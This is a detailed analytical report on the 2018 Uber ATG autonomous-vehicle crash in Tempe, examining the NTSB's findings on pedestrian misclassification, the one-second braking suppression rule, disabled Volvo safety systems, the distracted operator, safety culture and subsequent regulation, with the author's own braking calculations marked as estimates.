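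It is reasonable to be careful about assigning pedestrians the goal of crossing, because people often stand, wait or walk beside roads without stepping into traffic. If the software predicted that each of them would cross, the car would brake constantly. Arizona law also forbids crossing between adjacent junctions with traffic signals except at a marked crosswalk, but some people cross there anyway, and the software has to allow for that. The same set of laws requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on the road. ATG eventually treated crossing as one possible goal among others, so the car did not have to brake for everyone on the kerb.

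The NTSB concluded that people crossing away from crosswalks were a risk ATG should have expected when testing in a city, and ATG's training for vehicle operators shows that it did expect them. The three-week course covered jaywalking pedestrians, and on a closed track trainees had to react to motorised dummies representing pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers while the system was driving. The NTSB says in one place that this happened "routinely" and in another "occasionally". The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, so ATG had many opportunities to notice jaywalkers.

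There was some reason to expect people to cross near the crash site. One of the four signs on the median telling people not to cross stood about 30 feet from the point of impact, and a city has little reason to put up such signs where nobody is likely to cross. ATG's route maps included signs. At the NTSB's request, the city counted pedestrians and cyclists along roughly 500 feet of the road on one day in June 2018 and found 66 people on foot and 12 on bicycles, although the stretch had no sidewalk. A nearby musical event probably raised the numbers, and the NTSB does not say how many of them crossed the road.

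No pedestrian had been killed or injured at this spot in the previous ten years, so an engineer who looked only at past crashes would have seen no problem. But the operators reported jaywalkers even when no one had been hit.

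## Why the vehicle did not brake in the last 1.2 seconds

At 1.2 seconds before impact, ATG's software predicted for the first time that Herzberg was fully in the Volvo's path. The car did not brake hard because the system followed rules that ATG had written for emergencies. NTSB investigators examined the brakes and found no defect.

### The emergency rules

ATG defined an emergency situation as one where avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the jerk limit restricts how quickly braking can build up. A car slowing at 7 m/s² loses nearly 16 mph every second. That is hard braking, but Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could average about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road. Under the jerk limit, the car would need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

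The rules form a decision tree:

```
Would avoiding the collision take more than 7 m/s² of
deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk?

|-- No:  change speed or direction as usual
|
`-- Yes: emergency situation
         Withhold braking for 1 second, with no alert
         |
         |-- Operator takes over:  ADS disengages
         |-- Hazard has gone:      continue driving
         `-- Hazard remains:
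             Can braking within both limits prevent the collision?
             |-- Yes: brake, up to the limits
             `-- No:  sound an alert and slow down gradually
```

ATG called the one-second pause "action suppression." During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause started, and ATG expected her to notice the hazard herself.

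In the last branch, if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system did not use it, even to make the collision less severe.

Taken literally, these rules made hard braking unlikely after any suppression. A situation counted as an emergency only if the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and a second later the car would usually be much closer. Suppose a car travelling at 43 mph detects a stopped lorry 25 metres ahead. To stop in time it would have to slow at 7.4 m/s², which exceeds the permitted braking, so it waits. One second later the lorry is less than 6 metres away, and stopping would take 32 m/s², far more than an ordinary car can manage. The permitted braking could be enough after the pause only if the obstacle had moved or the first estimate had been wrong, so the system would have braked hard mainly for hazards that had become less serious. The NTSB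 does not make this point, and ATG's code may have contained exceptions that the NTSB did not describe.

### From 1.2 seconds to impact

The car was travelling at 43.2 mph when the emergency began, about 22 metres from the point of impact. It could no longer steer around Herzberg, and stopping in time would have required harder braking than the system's rules allowed, so the system began action suppression.

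Over the next second the car slowed to 40.5 mph, a deceleration of about 1.2 m/s², consistent with the planned slowdown for its turn. ATG had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, so no other system in the car would brake.

Suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, had not taken over. The permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the system planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert, which came too late for anyone to hear it and press the brake pedal. The operator began to steer just before the impact, which disengaged the ADS.

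Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not establish whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The recorded speeds suggest it may have. The car slowed from 40.5 to 39.0 mph in 0.18 seconds, a deceleration of about 3.7 m/s², or three times that of the previous second. But two readings so close together are weak evidence, and the extra braking would have reduced the impact speed by only about 1 mph.

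### How hard the car needed to brake

If a car brakes at a constant rate, the deceleration it needs to stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v* is

deceleration = *v*² / 2*d*

The decelerations in the table are this report's own estimates, calculated by applying this formula to the speeds in the NTSB's log.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to impact (m) | Deceleration needed to stop (m/s²) |
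|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 107 | 1.8 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 74 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 | 8.4 |

The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact as 350 and 243 feet. The other three are sums of the distances the car covered between log entries, counted back from the impact. This method gives 249 feet at 3.9 seconds, about 2% more than the NTSB's distance. If it overstates the distance at 1.5 seconds by the same proportion, the deceleration needed to stop rises from 6.8 to 7.0 m/s², which is ATG's limit. The deceleration needed at 1.2 seconds is clearly above the limit with or without this correction.

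The formula assumes that the brakes reach full strength immediately, which the jerk limit did not allow. From about 44 mph, the car would have travelled about 25 metres while its braking built up to 7 m/s², slowing by only 11 mph, and then another 16 metres before stopping. It therefore needed about 41 metres to stop, and it was last that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision.

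For the first 3.4 seconds after the radar detected Herzberg, the car could have stopped without exceeding either limit or triggering the emergency rules. It did not brake in that time because the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. The software first treated her as an obstacle 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop without exceeding the jerk limit.

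### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have achieved

Now suppose that the system had started emergency braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, without suppression and without the rule against mitigation. While braking builds up at a constant jerk *J*, the car's speed and the distance it has covered after *t* seconds are

speed = *v* − *Jt*² / 2

distance = *vt* − *Jt*³ / 6

Once deceleration reaches 7 m/s², it stays there. A starting speed of 43.2 mph and a remaining distance of 22.3 metres give the following impact speeds, which are also this report's own estimates.

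| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the planned slowdown (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with ATG's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately, with no jerk limit | about 18 mph |

ATG adopted the 20 m/s³ jerk limit after the crash. Under the old limit, the car would have reached Herzberg before it was braking at 7 m/s².

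These figures assume that deceleration started from zero, but the car was already slowing at roughly 1 m/s² for its turn. Including that slowdown lowers the estimates to about 31 mph under the old jerk limit and 22 mph under the new one. Under either assumption, ending suppression without also raising the jerk limit would have made much less difference.

Impact energy is proportional to the square of speed, so an impact at 35 mph has about a fifth less energy than one at 39 mph, and an impact at 23 mph has nearly two-thirds less. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, and these figures are not enough to determine whether Herzberg would have survived.

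Braking at 1.2 seconds would not have given the pedestrian enough time to get out of the way either. With the higher jerk limit, the car would have reached her about a quarter of a second later than it did. At her estimated walking speed of 5.4 feet per second, she would have moved another 16 inches in that time.

The Volvo could brake harder than ATG's limits allowed. Its average braking capacity was about 9 m/s², slightly more than the 8.4 m/s² needed at that moment, so immediate full-force braking might just have avoided the collision. The margin is less than 2 metres, which is too small to be confident that it would have.

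### The case for waiting

ATG told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms. A developmental system may detect a hazard that does not exist, and ATG did not want its cars to make extreme manoeuvres in response.

False alarms are a serious problem even for a system that is rarely wrong. Software that checks for hazards ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the car will brake hard three or four times an hour, and each time a driver behind may not stop soon enough. ATG's fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether any of those test cars had braked unexpectedly.

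Production vehicles also brake for hazards that do not exist. Land Line's *NHTSA* (2026), an article in a trucking magazine, describes a federal investigation into 18 complaints about false automatic braking on certain Freightliner trucks. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. Other truck drivers told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend had set off their brakes.

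The choice between braking and not braking depends on how likely the hazard is to be real and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *C*_false the cost of braking for nothing, and *C*_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. The expected cost of braking is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and the expected cost of not braking is *p* × *C*_miss. Braking is therefore the better choice when

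*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If failing to brake for a real hazard is 99 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real hazard is above 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph is so much worse than most unnecessary stops that the threshold should be low. But with a low threshold, the car will sometimes brake when there is almost certainly no hazard, which ATG wanted to avoid.

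The formula assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a fraction *r* of it, the condition becomes

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *r* × *C*_miss)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm and braking removes only a fifth of the harm, the threshold for braking hard rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is still very low. A fifth is roughly the reduction in impact energy under ATG's old jerk limit. ATG's rule against mitigation amounted to setting *r*, the fraction of harm that braking removes, to zero whenever the car could not avoid the collision completely. The threshold then becomes 100%, so the car never brakes hard in those cases, however certain the hazard is.

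After the one-second pause, the system ruled out hard braking unless it could still prevent the collision. This rule is difficult to justify by the risk of false alarms, because the software had already had a full second to check the hazard, and a hazard that remained was more likely to be real than it had been at the start. However, the extra second does not help much if the same perception error continues throughout, as it may when a guardrail looks like an obstacle.

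### What a second costs

Waiting for more evidence before braking makes sense only if the benefit of that evidence outweighs the loss of braking distance. At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in a second. If braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car just short of an obstacle, braking one second later means hitting it at about 37 mph, and even a 0.3-second delay means hitting it at about 20 mph.

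A designer can reduce the harm from false alarms, without delaying the response to real hazards, by having the car brake immediately and release the brakes if the hazard disappears. Suppose braking builds up at 20 m/s³ for 0.3 seconds, the software then recognises a false alarm, and the brakes release at the same rate. The car loses about 4 mph. Passengers would notice, and a driver following very closely might have to react, but this is much less dangerous than an unnecessary stop.

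The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be technically reasonable, because errors such as false alarms are normal in a developmental system. It objected to combining a one-second delay in braking with a refusal to brake when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, because this left fewer layers of protection. The NTSB concluded that the refusal increased the risk of testing on public roads, and that the size of that risk depended on what other protection was in place, which in practice meant the operator.

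According to the calculations, ATG had to change both the suppression rule and the rule against mitigation for the car to brake usefully in that situation. Without the rule against mitigation, the system could have braked once suppression ended, but with 0.2 seconds left this would have made almost no difference. Without suppression, the rule against mitigation would still have prevented hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact, because the permitted braking could not have avoided the collision.

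Press reports in 2018 also described pressure within ATG for a smoother ride. In the NTSB's account, ATG's only stated reason for suppression was false alarms, but the design fits both explanations. In ordinary driving, the ADS kept the car's movement smooth by adjusting steering and throttle. The low jerk limit also makes more sense as a way to protect comfort than safety, since it slowed the response to real hazards as much as to false ones.

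But an unnecessary emergency stop is both unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for the traffic behind. Engineers could have written the same rules to prevent either problem, so we cannot tell from the rules which concern mattered more. The press reports suggest that comfort was a plausible additional motive, but they do not establish that it was the reason for suppression.

### After the crash

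ATG first shortened the action-suppression pause to less than a second and tested the effect, then removed it entirely. The new software brakes in an emergency even if braking can only reduce the severity of the collision. With the jerk limit at 20 m/s³, the car reaches a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. The NTSB does not mention any change to the 7 m/s² limit.

ATG told the NTSB that these changes had not led to more false alarms or more hard braking for nonexistent hazards. This is encouraging, but it does not show that suppression had been unnecessary in Tempe, because ATG was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, and the NTSB reports no figures for how often the cars braked or how far they drove.

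The lower speed matters because a slower car needs much less distance to stop. Braking at a constant 7 m/s², a car stops in about 29 metres from 45 mph and about 9 metres from 25 mph. Suppose the software wrongly detects an object 20 metres ahead. Stopping in time from 45 mph would require braking at about 10 m/s², well within ATG's definition of an emergency. From 25 mph it would require about 3 m/s². The same perception error would cause much gentler braking at the lower speed, and ATG might not have counted it as a false emergency.

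Other changes could also have reduced false alarms. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that ATG removed suppression alongside other technical and operational changes. The retained tracking history, for example, may have made the software's predictions more stable. ATG's result therefore applies to the whole revised system at low speed. To isolate the effect of suppression, ATG would have had to run the old perception software without it at 45 mph, preferably on recorded data or a closed track.

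### US rules on false braking

No federal standard covered this trade-off in 2018. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, still had no requirements for AEB when the NTSB completed its report in 2019.

NHTSA issued such a standard, FMVSS No. 127, in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), it requires automatic emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks. These vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight.

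Between 62 and 90 mph, the standard requires a car to brake for a vehicle ahead, though it does not require the car to avoid the collision. This is the opposite of ATG's rule against mitigation.

Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the standard also tests for false activation. In one test the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake hard by itself in either.

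A system that never braked would pass both of these tests but fail the collision tests, so a manufacturer cannot solve the false-alarm problem just by making the brakes less responsive. But two staged scenes are weak evidence of how often a car will brake unnecessarily over thousands of miles of ordinary traffic. They do not include, for example, a shadow under an overpass or an object whose label keeps changing.

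The standard's future is uncertain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (2026), a translated Reuters report, the alliance's head, John Bozzella, said that without major changes the standard would make cars with AEB unpredictable and erratic to drive. His organisation has an obvious interest in a weaker rule, but ATG gave the same concern as its reason for suppression.

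On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking (AEB) requirement from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency said preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that AEB still could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal as a final rule.

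## What the NTSB concluded about cause

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB concluded that the crash happened because the operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the automated driving system. The statement does not mention the changing labels or the braking rules.

The board then listed five contributing factors. Three concern ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching an automated system closely once it has worked well for a while. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture at the company. The other two factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle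 testing.

The NTSB also made 19 findings, which cover much more ground than the statement of cause.

| Subject | Number of findings | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and path prediction | 1 | ATG did not adequately manage limitations it should have expected |
| Emergency braking | 1 | Refusing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable added risk |
| Backup for a developmental system | 1 | The risk from the system's limitations depends on the other layers of protection |
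| Volvo's safety systems | 2 | Switching them off removed a layer of protection, and restoring them put it back |
| Operator and oversight | 6 | An attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, and ATG rarely checked on its operators |
| Safety culture | 2 | ATG's weak safety culture helped create the conditions for the operator's distraction |
| Regulation | 3 | Federal and state oversight of testing was inadequate |
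| Pedestrian | 1 | She crossed unsafely, possibly because of drug use |
| Factors ruled out and emergency response | 2 | Fatigue, operator impairment, training and mechanical faults played no part, and help came promptly |

Only two of the six findings about the operator concern what she did or could have done. The other four are about how ATG supervised her and its other operators.

The level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood strongly indicated impairment, but the NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake for her.

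### Misclassification as an expected failure

The NTSB criticised ATG for testing a system still in development on public roads without enough protection against the system's errors. It did not criticise ATG for the classifier's mistakes themselves, because it considered object identification difficult for any ADS and expected a system at that stage to contain errors. A developer has to assume that the software will sometimes mislabel a person, and must provide another way to prevent a collision when it does.

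The NTSB's conclusion puts most of the responsibility on the design of the whole test programme, whether or not the classifier was learned. It does not settle how good a classifier must be before a company may test it among the public. A system that mislabels one pedestrian in ten needs far more backup than one that mislabels one in 100,000. The NTSB gives no error rate for ATG's classifier, and none of its recommendations sets a minimum standard for perception.

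In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony to a Senate committee, the board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), acknowledged that a "vision test" for an ADS would be difficult to devise. He argued that regulators should therefore assess all of a developer's safeguards together. Until such a test exists, a regulator can at least check whether a car has a second operator or a working emergency brake.

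### The safety systems ATG switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a package that included forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's automated driving system took over.

ATG and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. ATG had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should have priority.

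Volvo simulated what its own systems would have done in Tempe. Its engineers ran 20 simulations, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on the video from the car. The system detected that she was on a collision path when she was 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations, because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

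ATG's system recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's AEB would have started braking. At 1.4 seconds before impact, the car was about 26 metres away and needed to slow at about 7.3 m/s² to stop in time. (This estimate is not the NTSB's.) The car could slow at about 9 m/s². The larger difference is that Volvo's system would have braked at once, while ATG's waited for a second and then ruled out hard braking.

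The simulation probably makes Volvo's system look better than it was. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, even though ATG's software had failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night. In every variation, the pedestrian also walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

The results do not fit the system's stated limits very well either. According to the NTSB, City Safety could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The Volvo was travelling at nearly 44 mph, so an impact at under 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph. The NTSB does not explain the discrepancy, but the stated limits may have been conservative.

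A physical test partly resolves the doubt about the sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The final report does not give the number of runs or the impact speeds. The European New Car Assessment Programme had also tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. That car avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph, somewhat below the speed of the car in Tempe.

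The NTSB concluded from this evidence that the standard Volvo systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The tests don't support a much stronger conclusion. The NTSB also pointed out that ATG's system was in some ways worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced. Switching off the Volvo systems didn't violate any federal safety standard, because none required cars to have them.

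### What the operator was doing

The operator was Rafaela Vasquez, then 44, who had worked for ATG since June 2017. The NTSB analysed her gaze using video from a camera that faced her. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and she spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

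The operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident. It happened on the first lap, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue, about 23 minutes before the crash.

Vasquez claimed that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events, but the NTSB's data contradict this. *Death By Uber 4*, the last part of Green's critique of the official investigations, reports that she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The streaming records show that a programme was playing, but they don't prove that she was watching it at every moment. The camera shows her looking towards the place where she had put her phone, and on any of these accounts she was not watching the road.

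The board's conclusion also depends on what an attentive operator could have done. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The curve ended 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg had entered the left through lane. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of the end of the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, would have stopped in time.

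These limits seem too strict. The NTSB notes that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and appears to have subtracted this from the time left before impact. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed. At full braking, the Volvo needed about 22 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. By this calculation, an attentive operator had about 2.6 seconds after the curve to start braking, or 4.3 seconds after the first detection. These figures ignore the short time the brakes take to build up force.

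It is less certain how soon an attentive person would have noticed Herzberg. Four days after the crash, Tempe police drove the same car at night towards an officer who stood in the road with a bicycle, wearing similar dark clothing. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. However, the car was moving at 5 mph and the driver knew that someone would be there, so the test does not show that an ordinary driver would have noticed a person at that distance.

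### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez began her training, ATG put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and recorded unusual events. In September and October 2017, after installing a tablet in the cars that made events easier to record, ATG gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The company told the NTSB that the change allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road.

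The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the recording task, but a lone operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use it. The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to do the job properly. Vasquez probably would not have streamed a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat.

The loss of the second person was more serious because, in studies the NTSB cites, people were worse at noticing failures in automated systems that rarely failed. An operator who has to take over several times an hour has good reason to stay alert. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving, and most of that experience suggested that it could drive without her help.

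ATG could have discovered the problem from its own cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors doing these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use. ATG dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The reviews were too few and too selective to show how common phone use was, but 18 cases should have prompted ATG to review more video. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at ATG had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and the company had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

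ATG went back to two operators when it resumed testing. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person behind the wheel looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

### Safety culture

The NTSB uses "safety culture" to mean the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages safety. ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations had that responsibility in addition to other duties, and had no experience in safety management.

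ATG's policies often had little effect. The company required drug tests before employment, at random and after crashes, but it never tested Vasquez, even after Herzberg's death. The board found no sign that drugs had affected her. It used the lack of tests as evidence that ATG did not enforce its own rules, which made it more plausible that the company also neglected its rule on phones.

ATG's lack of a safety department helps explain why so many protections were missing at once. ATG switched off Volvo's systems for a technical reason, used action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, and removed the second operator for an operational reason. Each decision increased ATG's reliance on the person behind the wheel, and it was nobody's main job to assess their combined effect.

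### The argument over putting the operator first

Green agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. The board explained that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation and that ATG had given Vasquez this task. Green therefore thinks her inattention was a predictable result of how ATG had arranged the work and should not count as the probable cause. He would judge causes by who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash. By that standard, he considers ATG and Herzberg the main causes.

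He also accuses the NTSB of inconsistency. Transportation investigators have traditionally called the event closest to an accident its probable cause and treated earlier events as contributing factors. Herzberg's crossing and the failure of the ADS were also close to the impact, but the board listed the crossing only as a contributing factor and left the software failure out of the causal statement, although it covered that failure in its findings.

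This criticism of the wording is fair. The statement of probable cause is the part of the report most people will read, and anyone who reads only that won't learn that the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian. Green sees a wider bias in accident investigation, and he cites a review of 27 accidents in which the NTSB concluded that a human was the cause of 26. That figure is weaker evidence, because people do make mistakes in most accidents and it doesn't show how many of the 26 conclusions were wrong.

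Green also claims that it made no difference that Vasquez looked away, because very few people in her position would have avoided Herzberg even while watching the road. The darkness, the dark clothing and the unexpected place all made Herzberg harder to notice. But an attentive operator had between 2.6 and 4.3 seconds to start braking, and braking earlier would have reduced the impact speed even if the car had not quite stopped in time. Green cites some research suggesting that drivers need up to seven seconds to take over after a request from an automated system, but this is less relevant to an operator who is already watching the road with hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, as ATG required.

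He also argues that Vasquez could expect the system to ask her to take over in time. ATG's procedures did not guarantee this. ATG instructed operators to watch for hazards and intervene themselves, and the system gave no alert when action suppression began.

The NTSB treats Vasquez's behaviour as both a choice and an effect of her working conditions. It describes her looking away from the road for 26.5 seconds as deliberate distraction, and it calls prolonged distraction a typical result of automation complacency. Complacency explains why looking away felt safe to her, but she still chose to stream a television show against company rules. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a concurring statement that ATG had become complacent too, because it removed the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

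The wording of the probable cause had little influence on the remedies. The board put the operator first in its account of the cause, but it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, calling for safety plans, independent review and better monitoring of operators. This fits Green's view of prevention quite well.

### Cause and legal liability

Under federal regulations, NTSB investigations establish facts and do not determine anyone's legal rights or liabilities, so a finding of probable cause is not a finding of guilt. Federal law also bars the use of the board's accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages over the events they describe.

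Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one else faced criminal charges over the death.

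### Regulation and the six recommendations

In the United States, NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car that drives itself under human supervision does not fit clearly into either category. NHTSA asked developers for voluntary reports on their safety practices but did not evaluate the reports. By the time of the NTSB's final report, 16 companies had submitted safety reports to NHTSA, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. Arizona required no application for tests with an operator on board and had not changed this since the crash.

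Other states had stricter rules, but the NTSB did not present them as proven solutions. Pennsylvania's guidance, which the Tempe crash strongly influenced, called for two operators or extra training for tests above 25 mph, but applying for a permit was voluntary. California required developers to report how often their systems disengaged. Koopman and a co-author had criticised this rule because a developer could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving when it should hand over control.

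In letters dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked the recipients of its recommendations to respond within 90 days. The table gives the status of each recommendation as listed on the NTSB's undated web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Number | Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require safety self-assessment reports from anyone testing an ADS on public roads | Not marked closed |
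| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the reports and check that the safeguards are adequate | Not marked closed |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | Not marked closed |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts review applications before granting permits | Not marked closed |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures recommended to Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |
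| H-19-52 | ATG | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed 26 April 2024 |

NHTSA (2020) rejected mandatory reports in its reply that March. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information for safety, and it considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest approach for the time being. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. Its position is partly reasonable, because a regulator cannot easily evaluate a report without criteria. But NHTSA could have required reports from companies before it had a way to evaluate them, and the states would then have had more information.

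The NTSB can close a recommendation even if the recipient has not done what it asked. ATG told investigators in 2019 that its safety management system would take four to five years to complete, and by the time the board closed its recommendation about that system, another developer had acquired the company.

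## Changing one part at a time

We can use counterfactuals to test what each part of ATG's system contributed to the crash. In each one, we change a single part and keep everything else as the log recorded it, including Herzberg's walk across the road and the operator's distraction. We then apply the rules as the NTSB described them to work out what would have happened.

The log is good evidence of whether a change would have made the car brake, but less reliable for what would have happened next. Once the altered car brakes earlier than the real one did, it is in a different place and its sensors receive different data, so nobody knows what labels the software would have given from then on.

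### Eight single changes

The results in the table are inferences from the published rules and log, not test results.

| Single change | Likely result | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" from the first lidar detection onwards | Ordinary braking, no crash | The rules allowed a path based on a pedestrian's observed speed | Moderate |
| "Vehicle" or "bicycle" throughout | Crash, unless her sideways movement outweighed the lane goal | 1.1 seconds of stable "bicycle" did not change the predicted path | Moderate |
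| "Other" throughout | Crash | The rules treated such objects as static | Strong |
| Logged labels, history kept | Uncertain | Her positions showed the crossing, but the lane goal may have outweighed them | Weak |
| Logged labels, crossing goal added for pedestrians | Crash | The software never labelled her a pedestrian | Strong |
| Logged labels, "other" objects extrapolated | Slight early braking, then crash | The next change of label would have erased the history | Moderate |
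| No action suppression | Crash at a slightly lower speed | The rule against mitigation still ruled out hard braking | Strong |
| Braking allowed for mitigation | Crash at almost the same speed | Suppression left only 0.2 seconds to brake | Strong |

Of the changes considered here, only a correct and stable label would probably have prevented the crash by itself. The main doubt is that the NTSB's final report says only that the software "might" predict a crossing path for someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian. But the software had plenty of time to do so, because ordinary braking could have stopped the car if it began at least about 2.2 seconds before impact. Even if the software needed a full second of the "pedestrian" label to measure the pedestrian's speed, the label could have settled as late as 3.2 seconds before impact, two seconds after the lidar first detected her.

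A stable but wrong label would probably not have prevented the collision. If the software had classified her as a vehicle throughout, it would have kept her tracking history, but it would also have kept assigning her the goal of driving north in the next lane. By 2.2 seconds before impact, it would have had three seconds of positions showing that she had moved about 16 feet sideways and hardly at all along the road. Those positions fit a car following its lane very poorly, so the predictor might have dropped the goal. If it had not, the software would have detected the danger only when she entered the Volvo's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. Action suppression would then have lasted until 0.5 seconds before impact, leaving too little time for the permitted braking to prevent the collision.

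If the software had kept the tracking history but assigned the same labels, the same question about the lane goal would arise. The software treated "other" objects as static, so the history could have helped only while the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", which is when the lane goal applied. The reset rule was a serious flaw, but there is only weak evidence that removing it alone would have saved Herzberg.

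Adding the missing crossing goal alone would have made no difference, because ATG's later version applied only to pedestrians and the software never classified Herzberg as one.

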